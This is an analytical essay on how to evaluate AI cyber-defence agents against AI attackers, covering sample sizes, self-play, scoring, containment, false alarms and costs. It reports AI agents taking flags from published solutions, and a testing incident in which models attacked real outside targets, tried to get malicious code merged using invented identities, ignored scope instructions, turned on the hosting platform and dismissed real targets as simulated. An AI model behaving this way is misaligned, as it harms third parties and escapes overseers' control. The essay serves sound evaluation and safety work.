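Ten attempts, the number AISI gave Mythos Preview at "The Last Ones", leave the true success rate very uncertain. One way to express this is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate p that lies close enough to the observed share s:

|s − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If an attacker succeeds in six of ten undefended runs and three of ten defended ones, the defender may have halved the attacker's success rate or made no difference. The 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate is 31% to 83% without the defender and 11% to 60% with it. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives slightly wider intervals.

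A perfect record is also less reassuring than it sounds. A defender with a true breach rate of p survives n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n, which for ten runs falls to 5% when p is about 26%. A defender that loses a quarter of the time therefore still has a better than 1 in 20 chance of ten wins in a row. More runs lower the limit:

| Runs without a breach | Highest breach rate still plausible (one-sided 95%) |
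|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost and time on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $10,000 and take about 900 hours, not counting the defender. The runs could happen in parallel on copies of the range, so a large company or a government institute could afford them. Showing that the breach rate is below 1% would cost about $50,000 for the attacker alone.

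Showing that a defender helps at all takes fewer runs, provided the attacker is strong. Suppose a defender survives all ten runs. If the attacker succeeded in only three of ten undefended runs, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.21 by Fisher's exact test). If the attacker succeeded in five, the p-value is 0.03, and if it succeeded in all ten, about 0.00001. Counting the machines lost in each run, as well as the wins, also gives the tester more information for the same money.

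### The same model on both sides

Many of the matches so far have pitted a model against itself. If a model never generates a certain attack, it won't try it as the attacker and may not guard against it as the defender, so the test wouldn't reveal the weakness. Something similar happened with KataGo, which learned Go mainly by playing against itself and was left with a weakness that separately trained opponents exploited.

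In the tournament by Jain and colleagues, each of three models attacked itself and both of the others, so the results can be used to check whether shared blind spots protect defenders. Attackers won 46 of 315 battles (14.6%) against their own model and 62 of 630 (9.8%) against the others, the opposite of what would be expected if shared blind spots protected defenders. In both groups of battles, the three models attacked equally often and defended equally often, so differences in overall skill probably don't explain the gap. But the gap is only modest evidence (p = 0.03, treating every battle as independent), and GPT-5.4 did no better against itself than Gemini did against GPT-5.4.

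The defended enterprise range also tested an Opus attacker against two defenders, Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini. Both defenders left the factory passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker found them both times. Opus as an attacker therefore found a weakness that Opus as a defender had missed, and two different models made the same mistake as defenders. With one run each, this is only an example, but it suggests that using different models for the two sides is not always necessary or always enough.

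Mixed pairings can't reveal an attack that every current model would miss. Human attackers or, as in Go, a different kind of search might find it. Reading the logs can also reveal weaknesses that the attacker never reached. On the military range, where the Opus defender lost no machines, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that it had left some application passwords unchanged and had set firewall rules that would disappear after a restart.

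### How the attacker won

An attacker can get the right answer without carrying out the attack that the test was meant to measure. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. They counted a flag as backed by execution if the record showed a real attack on the target before the flag first appeared, and the flag came from the target. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each labelled the attempts, because a single judge might have favoured models from its own family. Security researchers judged a sample without seeing the labels, and agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solves and 86.7% of the labels for solves without a demonstrated attack.

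Of 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9% were backed by an attack the agent had carried out. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the flag by reasoning. In most of the remaining 16.2%, the challenge had left the flag where the agent could read it, and only 17 cases involved memory or an outside source. In one Cybench attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there.

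A real intruder would also use a password left in the open, so an exposed flag may represent a real weakness. A published solution is different because nobody publishes one for an operator's own network. Requiring an executed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points and changed their order considerably (rank correlation 0.60). This standard is strict because it also rejects flags that agents legitimately worked out.

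A similar problem nearly led Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues to conclude that a team of agents is a stronger attacker than a single agent. On Dante, a team of Opus 4.6 agents captured 19 of the 27 flags, more than any other set-up. The researchers then discovered that the agents had fetched published solutions, so they invalidated the run. They could verify only 14 of the team's flags, the same number a single Opus 4.6 agent had captured.

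A test can make a defender look weaker or stronger than it is. If the attacker gets around the defence by a route that no real network would offer, such as reading the defender's instructions on a shared computer, the defender looks too weak. If the attacker uses published solutions in the undefended baseline, it looks too capable, and the defender gets too much credit when the attacker later fails.

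Testers can't find such cases by searching for suspicious commands. When Milner and colleagues tried this, their keyword search marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags backed by execution and 29.0% of the unsupported ones. The same command can be honest analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, so someone has to follow the whole sequence of actions. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators do this and check their interpretation against the transcript.

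### Matches that nobody can repeat

The matches between copies of Claude Sonnet 4 ran on Battlegrounds, a Hack The Box service that has since been discontinued. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out that nobody can now reproduce any benchmark that depended on it. A developer therefore cannot test whether a newer defender would beat Sonnet 4's record there.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used MHBench partly because it is open source. But their two professional ranges are not public, so most outsiders can't repeat the defenders' hardest sessions. An attacker model can also become unavailable if a company withdraws it or changes it under the same name.

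An open-weight attacker stays available as long as someone keeps the files, so it is useful as a permanent opponent even when stronger closed models exist. If a match can't be repeated, others can at least check the result from its records. Mamun and colleagues published the full logs of their agents and of the model that judged them.

### Attackers that leave the range

A live attacker can harm people outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

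In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of the test environment. It had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the intended limits, but other agents behaved the same way with correct instructions. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity, but nobody had set up monitoring for the evaluation itself.

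The incident also made the runs less independent than they must be for the confidence intervals to be valid. One agent left public messages telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left.

AISI promised tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that the intended route works. It had made these changes by 1 October. Mathur reports that it ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic now requires outside testers to use hardened environments without internet access and to check whether a task is impossible. Testers must also have the model look for flaws in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.

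The check for impossible tasks is hard to apply to a defended range, because a good defender tries to make the attacker's task impossible. A tester can use an undefended run to confirm that the task has a solution, but the defender may then remove that solution. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw something similar. When their attackers could not reach the intended targets, they turned to the platform that hosted the range, its management network and the defender's own machine, until the researchers explicitly put these off limits. Strong containment is therefore more important when the defender is better.

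Instructions alone do not reliably keep a model within the scope of a test. In later, fully simulated AISI tests, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on outside software in 29.2% of runs. It still did so occasionally after AISI specified which parts of the environment were in scope, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). As AISI (2026) argues, a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

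Containment can change the result of a test. Without internet access, an attacker model can't download tools as a real attacker would, but it also can't look up solutions. Milner and colleagues cite *CTFusion*, a benchmark on which web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the submitted flags came from public solutions. Cutting off the internet therefore removes some of the attacker's real capability and some of its false wins, in unknown proportions.

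An attacker may also act differently if it decides that its surroundings are fake. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated, as it had in the original incident. An attacker that thinks a network is fake might take less care to stay hidden, which would favour a defender that relies on alerts.

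### What fixed tests still do well

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, and a recorded attack can't harm anyone outside the test. Because every version of a defender faces the same attacks, fixed tests can also detect small changes between versions. Suppose a defender stops 480 of 500 recorded attacks, and its next version stops 470. If the two versions had faced different attacks, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). But if the new version misses the same 20 attacks and 10 others, chance would produce such a one-sided change only about 1 time in 500. The developer also knows which 10 attacks to investigate.

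Software developers call this a regression test and run one after every change. For a defender model, it can catch the forgetting that leads to cycling.

Comparing results across years also requires a test that stays the same. AISI could show that GPT-6 Astra was a large advance on GPT-5.6 Sol because both had attempted the same undefended range. AISI expects to test other companies' models on Zero Energy, but it also plans to fix the router error and add a starting position outside the network. After those changes, new results will be comparable with the first ones only if AISI also keeps running the original version.

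A test that stays the same for years may become easier as its solutions spread. In *CTFusion*, agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older, reused benchmark and 6.3% of those in live competitions. Memorization could explain part of this gap, though the live challenges may also have been harder. Testers should therefore keep some of their fixed tasks private.

Fixed tests can also help compare live results from different laboratories. Suppose one laboratory's defender loses 10% of its matches and another's loses 30%, but each laboratory used its own attacker. The loss rates alone don't show which defender is better. If both attackers also attempt the same fixed challenges, and the first laboratory's attacker solves far fewer of them, the first defender's lower loss rate may only reflect a weaker opponent.

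## What an evaluation of a defender must measure

No experiment described so far measures everything an operator needs to know before choosing a defender. The defended ranges used only one attacker model, the three-model tournament had no network to protect, and the Hack The Box matches had no undefended baseline. A tester could combine the useful parts of each in eight steps:

1. State what the defender protects, what counts as a loss and what the attacker may spend.
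2. Freeze the defender.
3. Run every attacker on the same network with no defender.
4. Run a panel of different attackers against the defender.
5. Add ordinary activity to the network, including in some sessions with no attack.
6. Repeat every pairing, and restore the network each time.
7. Report each quantity separately, along with the worst result on the panel.
8. Name the date or event that will trigger a retest.

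These runs yield nine quantities:

| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Attacker progress prevented | (b − x)/b, where b is the attacker's average progress without the defender and x its progress with it |
| Time to detection | From the attacker's first action on the network to the first alarm that correctly points to it |
| Time to containment | From the same first action to the step that cuts the attacker off, if it gains nothing afterwards |
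| False alarms | Incidents that the defender reports in error, per day of ordinary activity |
| Availability | Share of scripted user checks that succeed |
| Damage done by the defender | Availability lost and weaknesses added in sessions with no attacker, plus any the logs reveal in the others |
| Cost | Model fees, computing and staff time per day of defence |
| Worst result | Highest average loss to any attacker on the panel |
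| Slope | Rise in the log-odds of a breach for each doubling of the attacker's time horizon |

### Before the first run

UK AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three jobs that AI can do for defenders: hardening systems, detecting and investigating threats, and responding to them. The tester should specify which of these jobs the defender must do, because each needs different starting conditions. A defender that hardens a network needs time before the attack, like the 30-minute head start on the professional ranges. A defender that only responds should take over a network somebody else has already set up.

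Freezing the defender means recording its model version, prompt, scaffold, tools and permissions, and keeping them the same in every run. As with attackers, recording only the model's name isn't enough. In Kassianik and colleagues' first set of runs on the BOTS v1 investigation exercise, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 91.4% of the points, but in a later set it earned 78.8%. The scores of GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna also fell, by 14 and 12 percentage points. The cause is unclear, as is the cause of Sol's rise on Cybench between the same two sets of runs.

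A tester who rents the defender from a provider can't rule out such changes, but can take precautions. The tester can alternate defended and undefended runs, so that a change in the attacker model affects both, and can give the defender a few fixed tasks at the start and end of the evaluation. If its score on those tasks shifts, the runs in between may not all have tested the same defender.

If a defender keeps notes between attacks, the tester must either restore the same notes before every run, which makes the runs comparable, or let the defender keep learning and treat each sequence of attacks as one observation.

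The plan should also include the retest date and the growth in attackers that the tester will tolerate. A tester who sets these after seeing a good score may be tempted to choose values that keep the score valid for longer.

### The attacker panel

An attacker panel is a set of attackers that every defender faces. It should include at least a script, an older model, the strongest model available and an attacker adapted to the defender being tested. The script and an older model with open weights let evaluators compare defenders tested years apart. The adapted attacker practises against a frozen copy of the defender before the scored runs.

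Here are invented results for one defender on a network of 20 machines, averaged over ten runs with the defender and ten without:

| Attacker | Machines lost, undefended | Machines lost, defended | Progress prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Older model | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| Strongest model | 15 | 6 | 60% |
| Strongest model after practice | 15 | 12 | 20% |

The defender prevents 67.5% of the attackers' progress on average. Adding a second attack script that also fails would raise that average to 74%, but the worst result would still be 12 lost machines. An evaluation should measure the worst result by the losses that remain, because an attacker that takes one machine with or without the defender does little harm, even though the defender prevents 0% of its progress.

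The difference between the last two rows shows how much the defender relies on attackers not knowing it. With the same attacker model, practice doubled the losses from 6 machines to 12. The row with practice takes the most work to produce, since the attacker may need many practice sessions on a realistic network, and the tester has to report how many it had. If practice makes no difference, the tester still needs evidence that the attacker searched competently for weaknesses.

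Random variation makes the worst of several averages look worse than it is. If the four attackers were equally dangerous, one would still come out highest by chance. The tester can correct for this by repeating the worst pairing and reporting the results of the new runs.

The panel requires 80 runs, which may still be too few to estimate the slope. Suppose the older model has a time horizon of two hours and the strongest has one of eight hours, a difference of two doublings. In 30 runs each, the older model breaches the network 3 times and the strongest 9 times. The log-odds of a breach rise from −2.20 to −0.85, so the slope is 1.35/2, or about 0.7 per doubling, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.4. The tester should leave the adapted attacker out of this calculation, because its gains from practice could be mistaken for an effect of the newer model.

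### Detection and containment times

A single run can give very different times to detection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that alias2-mini took 20 minutes to notice the attacker on the enterprise range, but also that it detected suspicious connections within 54 seconds. They also describe it as ten times faster than Opus, although Opus took two hours, which is only six times as long as 20 minutes. Someone has to check the logs to find the first alarm that pointed to the attacker.

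Average detection time is misleading if it leaves out missed attacks. Suppose one defender detects five of ten attacks, each after 10 minutes, and misses the rest, while another detects all ten, each after 30 minutes. The first has the better average, but most operators would prefer the second. The tester should report the share of all attacks, including missed ones, that the defender detected within 10 minutes, 30 minutes and so on.

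Containment matters more to the operator than detection, since early alarms like alias2-mini's don't save any machines unless the defender also cuts the attacker off. On the military range, Opus blocked the attacker after 48 minutes. The attacker then spent about six hours failing to find a way around the block, which is good evidence that it worked. The testers would not have had this evidence if they had stopped the session when the defender declared the attack over.

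A block also has to survive a restart, unlike some of the firewall rules Opus set in that session. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses restarts to test attackers. An attacker model gets limited access to a machine that somebody has already broken into, and tries to make that access permanent. The evaluator then withdraws the original login, restarts services or reboots the machine, and checks whether the attacker can still get in. A tester could also use restarts to check that a defender's blocks still hold before counting an attack as contained.

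### False alarms and base rates

Suppose a defender monitors a million harmless events and ten attacks each day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events and catches nine of the attacks, it raises 1,000 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 84 hours of staff time every day.

In general, if there are A attacks and N harmless events, and the defender flags a share c of the attacks and a share f of the harmless events, the share of alarms that are real is

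cA / (cA + fN).

Harmless events so outnumber attacks that the false-alarm rate f affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the catch rate c does. Catching all ten attacks instead of nine would raise that share from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the defender could flag only about one harmless event in 111,000.

A test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless events hides this problem. On 1,000 of each, the same defender would catch 900 attacks and raise one false alarm, so 99.9% of its alarms would be real. The tester should therefore report the catch rate c and the false-alarm rate f separately, so that operators can calculate the share of real alarms for their own numbers of attacks and harmless events.

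"Precision" normally means the share of positive results that are correct, which can cause confusion when the results are detection rules rather than alarms. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a system that turns written threat reports into candidate detection rules with 92% precision, meaning that 92% of the candidate rules are correct. A correct rule can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it describes is also common among ordinary users.

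Some tests of prompt-injection detectors do measure false alarms. *CAITLYN* (2026), which describes a system that writes its own defences against new injections, compares several detectors on the same set of harmless texts and four sets of attacks. Two language models acting as judges caught every attack in one set without raising a false alarm. On two harder sets, this kind of detector caught 50.0% and 63.2% of the attacks. Reporting only the first set would have hidden these misses.

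A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless texts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3% (the one-sided 95% limit), or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless events. Speed also matters at this scale. CAITLYN's detector takes 2.1 to 2.5 seconds per check, so checking a million items a day would require 24 to 29 copies running at once.

On a network, the tester should count incidents instead of alerts. On the military range, Opus received 4,157 alerts in the 32 minutes before it detected the attacker. The attacker probably caused most of them. If each alert counted as a correct alarm, 1,000 false alarms would be only 19% of the total, but if the whole attack counted as one incident, they would be 1,000 of 1,001 alarms.

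#### Ordinary activity

False alarms only occur if there is harmless activity, so the tester needs simulated users who log in, send mail, install updates and occasionally mistype their passwords. Sessions with users and no attacker give the clearest count of false alarms, because every alarm in them is false.

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, added normal activity in some of their tests. Their attacker and defender models take turns on a Windows network, and a third model judges each round. The defender reads one minute of system logs at a time and decides whether an intrusion is under way. It comes in three strengths:

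| Defender | Ordinary activity in the logs | Signature rules | Information about the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Yes | No | No |
| Medium | No | Yes | No |
| Strong | No | Yes | Yes |

The attacker succeeded most often against the weak defender and least often against the strong one. The weak defender faced added ordinary activity but also lacked the signature rules, so this result doesn't show how much the activity contributed. The strong defender never had to find an attack among harmless events, which a real defender must do all day. A better design would run every defender both with and without the added activity.

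A false alarm does more harm when the defender acts on its own. If the defender only alerts a person, that person loses a few minutes, but if it disconnects a machine, a legitimate user may lose a day's work. The tester should count these wrongful actions separately from false alerts.

### Side effects and costs

Balassone and colleagues call for measures of partial break-ins, lost availability and the side effects of a defence. Availability can be measured through the simulated users, because every failed login or undelivered message counts as a failed check. The checks have to cover enough of what real users do. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) criticize software-patching benchmarks for including few tests of legitimate use. A patch that breaks a rarely used feature can pass such a benchmark.

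Sessions without an attacker also show what the defender breaks by itself. If availability is 99.8% with no defender and 97.3% with one, the defender has reduced availability by 2.5 percentage points. Weaknesses that the defender adds are harder to count, because a password left in a script, for example, causes no trouble until an attacker finds it. Someone has to inspect the network after each run to find these weaknesses.

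Reported costs usually leave out human labor. Kassianik and colleagues count model use and outside data services but exclude the log platform, storage and the time analysts spend reviewing answers. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $28.80 for 93 attempts at BOTS questions, or 31 cents each. An analyst paid $60 an hour earns that much in 19 seconds, so reviewing an answer would probably cost more than producing it. A defender that is cheap to run but raises many false alarms may therefore cost more overall than one with a more expensive model and fewer false alarms.

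The cost of a single run is also an unreliable basis for a budget. On MHBench, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues paid $51 when six copies of alias2-mini each defended one machine, but only $2.15 when thirty copies did. The larger network should have cost more, and they don't explain why it didn't.

### What extra spending buys

Kassianik and colleagues found in their July 2026 study that attack and defence respond differently to spending. Success on the Cybench attack tasks kept rising as spending increased, and DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after 800 tool calls. On the BOTS defence investigation, the strongest models were near their maximum within about 20 tool calls per question.

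They also replayed finished runs as if each attempt had stopped at $0.80, and compared the result with the full run:

| Model | Attack at $0.80 | Attack, full run | Defence at $0.80 | Defence, full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Opus and DeepSeek gained more from extra spending as attackers, but GPT-5.5 gained more as a defender. Opus and GPT-5.5 each improved more on the test where they had more room to improve, so a ceiling on the scores could explain both results. A ceiling can't explain DeepSeek's result, because its defender score stayed at 73.0%, well below the maximum. When the testers raised its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 in a new run, it scored only 0.9 percentage points higher (95% interval −4.9 to +6.9).

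Kassianik and colleagues suggest that the extra calls often come after a defender has missed the important field or step in the logs. This fits what happened on the enterprise range, where alias2-mini ran 66 agents in parallel, mostly on the wrong things. But the BOTS result covers only 31 questions about two old incidents.

The limit of about 20 calls probably wouldn't apply against a live attacker. A BOTS question has an answer in a finished log, and further searching is useless once the defender has found it. A live attacker keeps producing new evidence, and the defender has to keep looking for as long as the attacker might be there. During the military session of almost seven hours, checking every five minutes would take about 80 calls, even if every check found nothing.

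Only a few calls per incident might still be useful. If the defender recognizes the intruder's login and disables the account, it may not matter whether it used 10 calls or 100. But the attacker can use a larger budget to try other routes, and each new route may require another investigation. A defender that stops investigating after the first route could miss the second.

A tester can vary both budgets to find out whether spending more on defence offsets spending more on attack. Separate tests of attack and defence can't show this. For example, the tester could run all four combinations of a $50 or $500 attack budget and a $5 or $50 defence budget. If losses rise with the attacker's budget and hardly change with the defender's, an operator can't compensate for richer attackers by spending more on the same defender. If the larger defence budget offsets the larger attack budget, the operator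 can work out what protection costs.

### Why one combined score hides too much

Combining the nine quantities into a single score can hide differences that matter to a buyer. For example, if the score is the share of the attacker's progress prevented multiplied by availability, a defender that prevents 90% of progress with 90% availability scores 0.81, and so does one that prevents 81% with full availability. The first might suit an archive but not a hospital, which needs its systems to stay available.

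Adding false alarms, cost and the worst result to the score would require more weights, and different operators would need different weights. A developer could also raise a combined score by improving whatever is easiest. If each percentage point of availability counts as much as a point of progress prevented, a defender that allows more break-ins can make up the lost points by interfering less with the network.

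If an evaluation reports availability, false alarms and worst-case loss separately, an operator can first rule out the defenders it couldn't use. A hospital might reject any defender with less than 99.9% availability or more than 20 false alarms a day, then choose the one with the lowest worst-case loss from the rest. Another operator can apply its own limits to the same results without running a new test.

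### What existing tests cover

Most tests of defenders still use recorded data. Wu and colleagues report that the best model scored 0.606 out of 1 on *ExCyTIn-Bench*, so models still have room to improve. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) is much broader, with 30 kinds of task and 452,293 items from 23 sources. A benchmark that broad can show which parts of an analyst's job a model handles badly, but it still doesn't test the model against an opponent.

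CyberPersistBench has live attackers and fixed defences. Chen and colleagues ran five models on the same 128 tasks with security controls off and on. The controls included signature checks on software and rules about which programs may run. Each model had three attempts at a task, and one success was enough:

| Attacker | Controls off | Controls on | Progress prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | 67% |
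| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 40.6% | 10.9% | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | 71% |

The controls prevented about the same share of each attacker's baseline successes for all five attackers, although the reduction in percentage points was more than twice as large for DeepSeek (29.7) as for Kimi (13.3). The choice of attacker therefore matters less here than in the tournament. One reason may be that the attackers barely adapted. When a control blocked them, they usually treated it as an ordinary error and repeated the command with small changes. An attacker that recognized the control and looked for a way around it might do much better than these five did.

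The controls don't react either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they set up the defences in advance, and suggest that future work run longer tests in which attacker and defender adapt to each other. Their results are useful to an operator because they measure how well certain settings hold up against current models, but they don't measure how well a model defends.

Their scoring gives an attacker credit only if the machine's legitimate services still work at the end. This requirement lowered DeepSeek's success rate on the full set of 203 tasks from 40.9% to 37.9%. The same check would also work well for defenders, because it would catch a defender that stops attacks by breaking the service.

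#### The British government's trial

In the UK, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search published government code for weaknesses. They made 407 findings, some critical. One would have let an outsider run code on a machine that builds a major government service. The organisations fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

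In the trial, models found real flaws in code that people had already reviewed for publication. How many attacks this prevented is unknown, because the trial had no attacker and no comparison with code that the teams left alone. Some of the findings were already known and covered by other protections.

The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding. As in the BOTS study, that leaves out staff time, which may have cost more. In one team, a person checked every line and dealt with the false positives. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that models produce possible findings far faster than people can check them, but it gives no false-positive rate. That rate would be the most useful number to add in the planned second phase, which will extend the trial to more departments and to unpublished code.

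#### Coverage by quantity

The table compares these tests with those from earlier sections:

| Test | Opponent | Undefended runs | Detection time | False alarms | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOTS v1 (Kassianik and colleagues) | Recorded attack | No | No | No | No |
| Detector test in *CAITLYN* | Fixed attacks | No | Only time per check | Yes | No |
| CyberPersistBench (Chen and colleagues) | Live attackers, fixed defences | Yes | No | No | Only harm done by the attacker |
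| Cyber Grand Challenge | Live systems | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hack The Box matches (Balassone and colleagues) | Live attacker | No | No | No | Yes |
| Defended ranges (Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues) | Live attacker | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| UK government trial (Government Cyber Coordination Centre) | None | No | No | Checked by people, no rate given | No |

None of the tests with a live attacker reports false alarms, so they don't show whether a defender that caught an intruder would also have disrupted ordinary work. None includes an attacker that had practised against the defender it faced, or runs one defender model against successive generations of attackers.

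The defended ranges would need the fewest changes. Testers already have undefended runs and detection times for them, and adding simulated users to the sessions they already run would let them measure both false alarms and availability. Adding a second attacker model would take more work, because it needs its own undefended runs, but it would provide the first evidence on whether a defender's results on those ranges depend on Opus 4.6 being the attacker.
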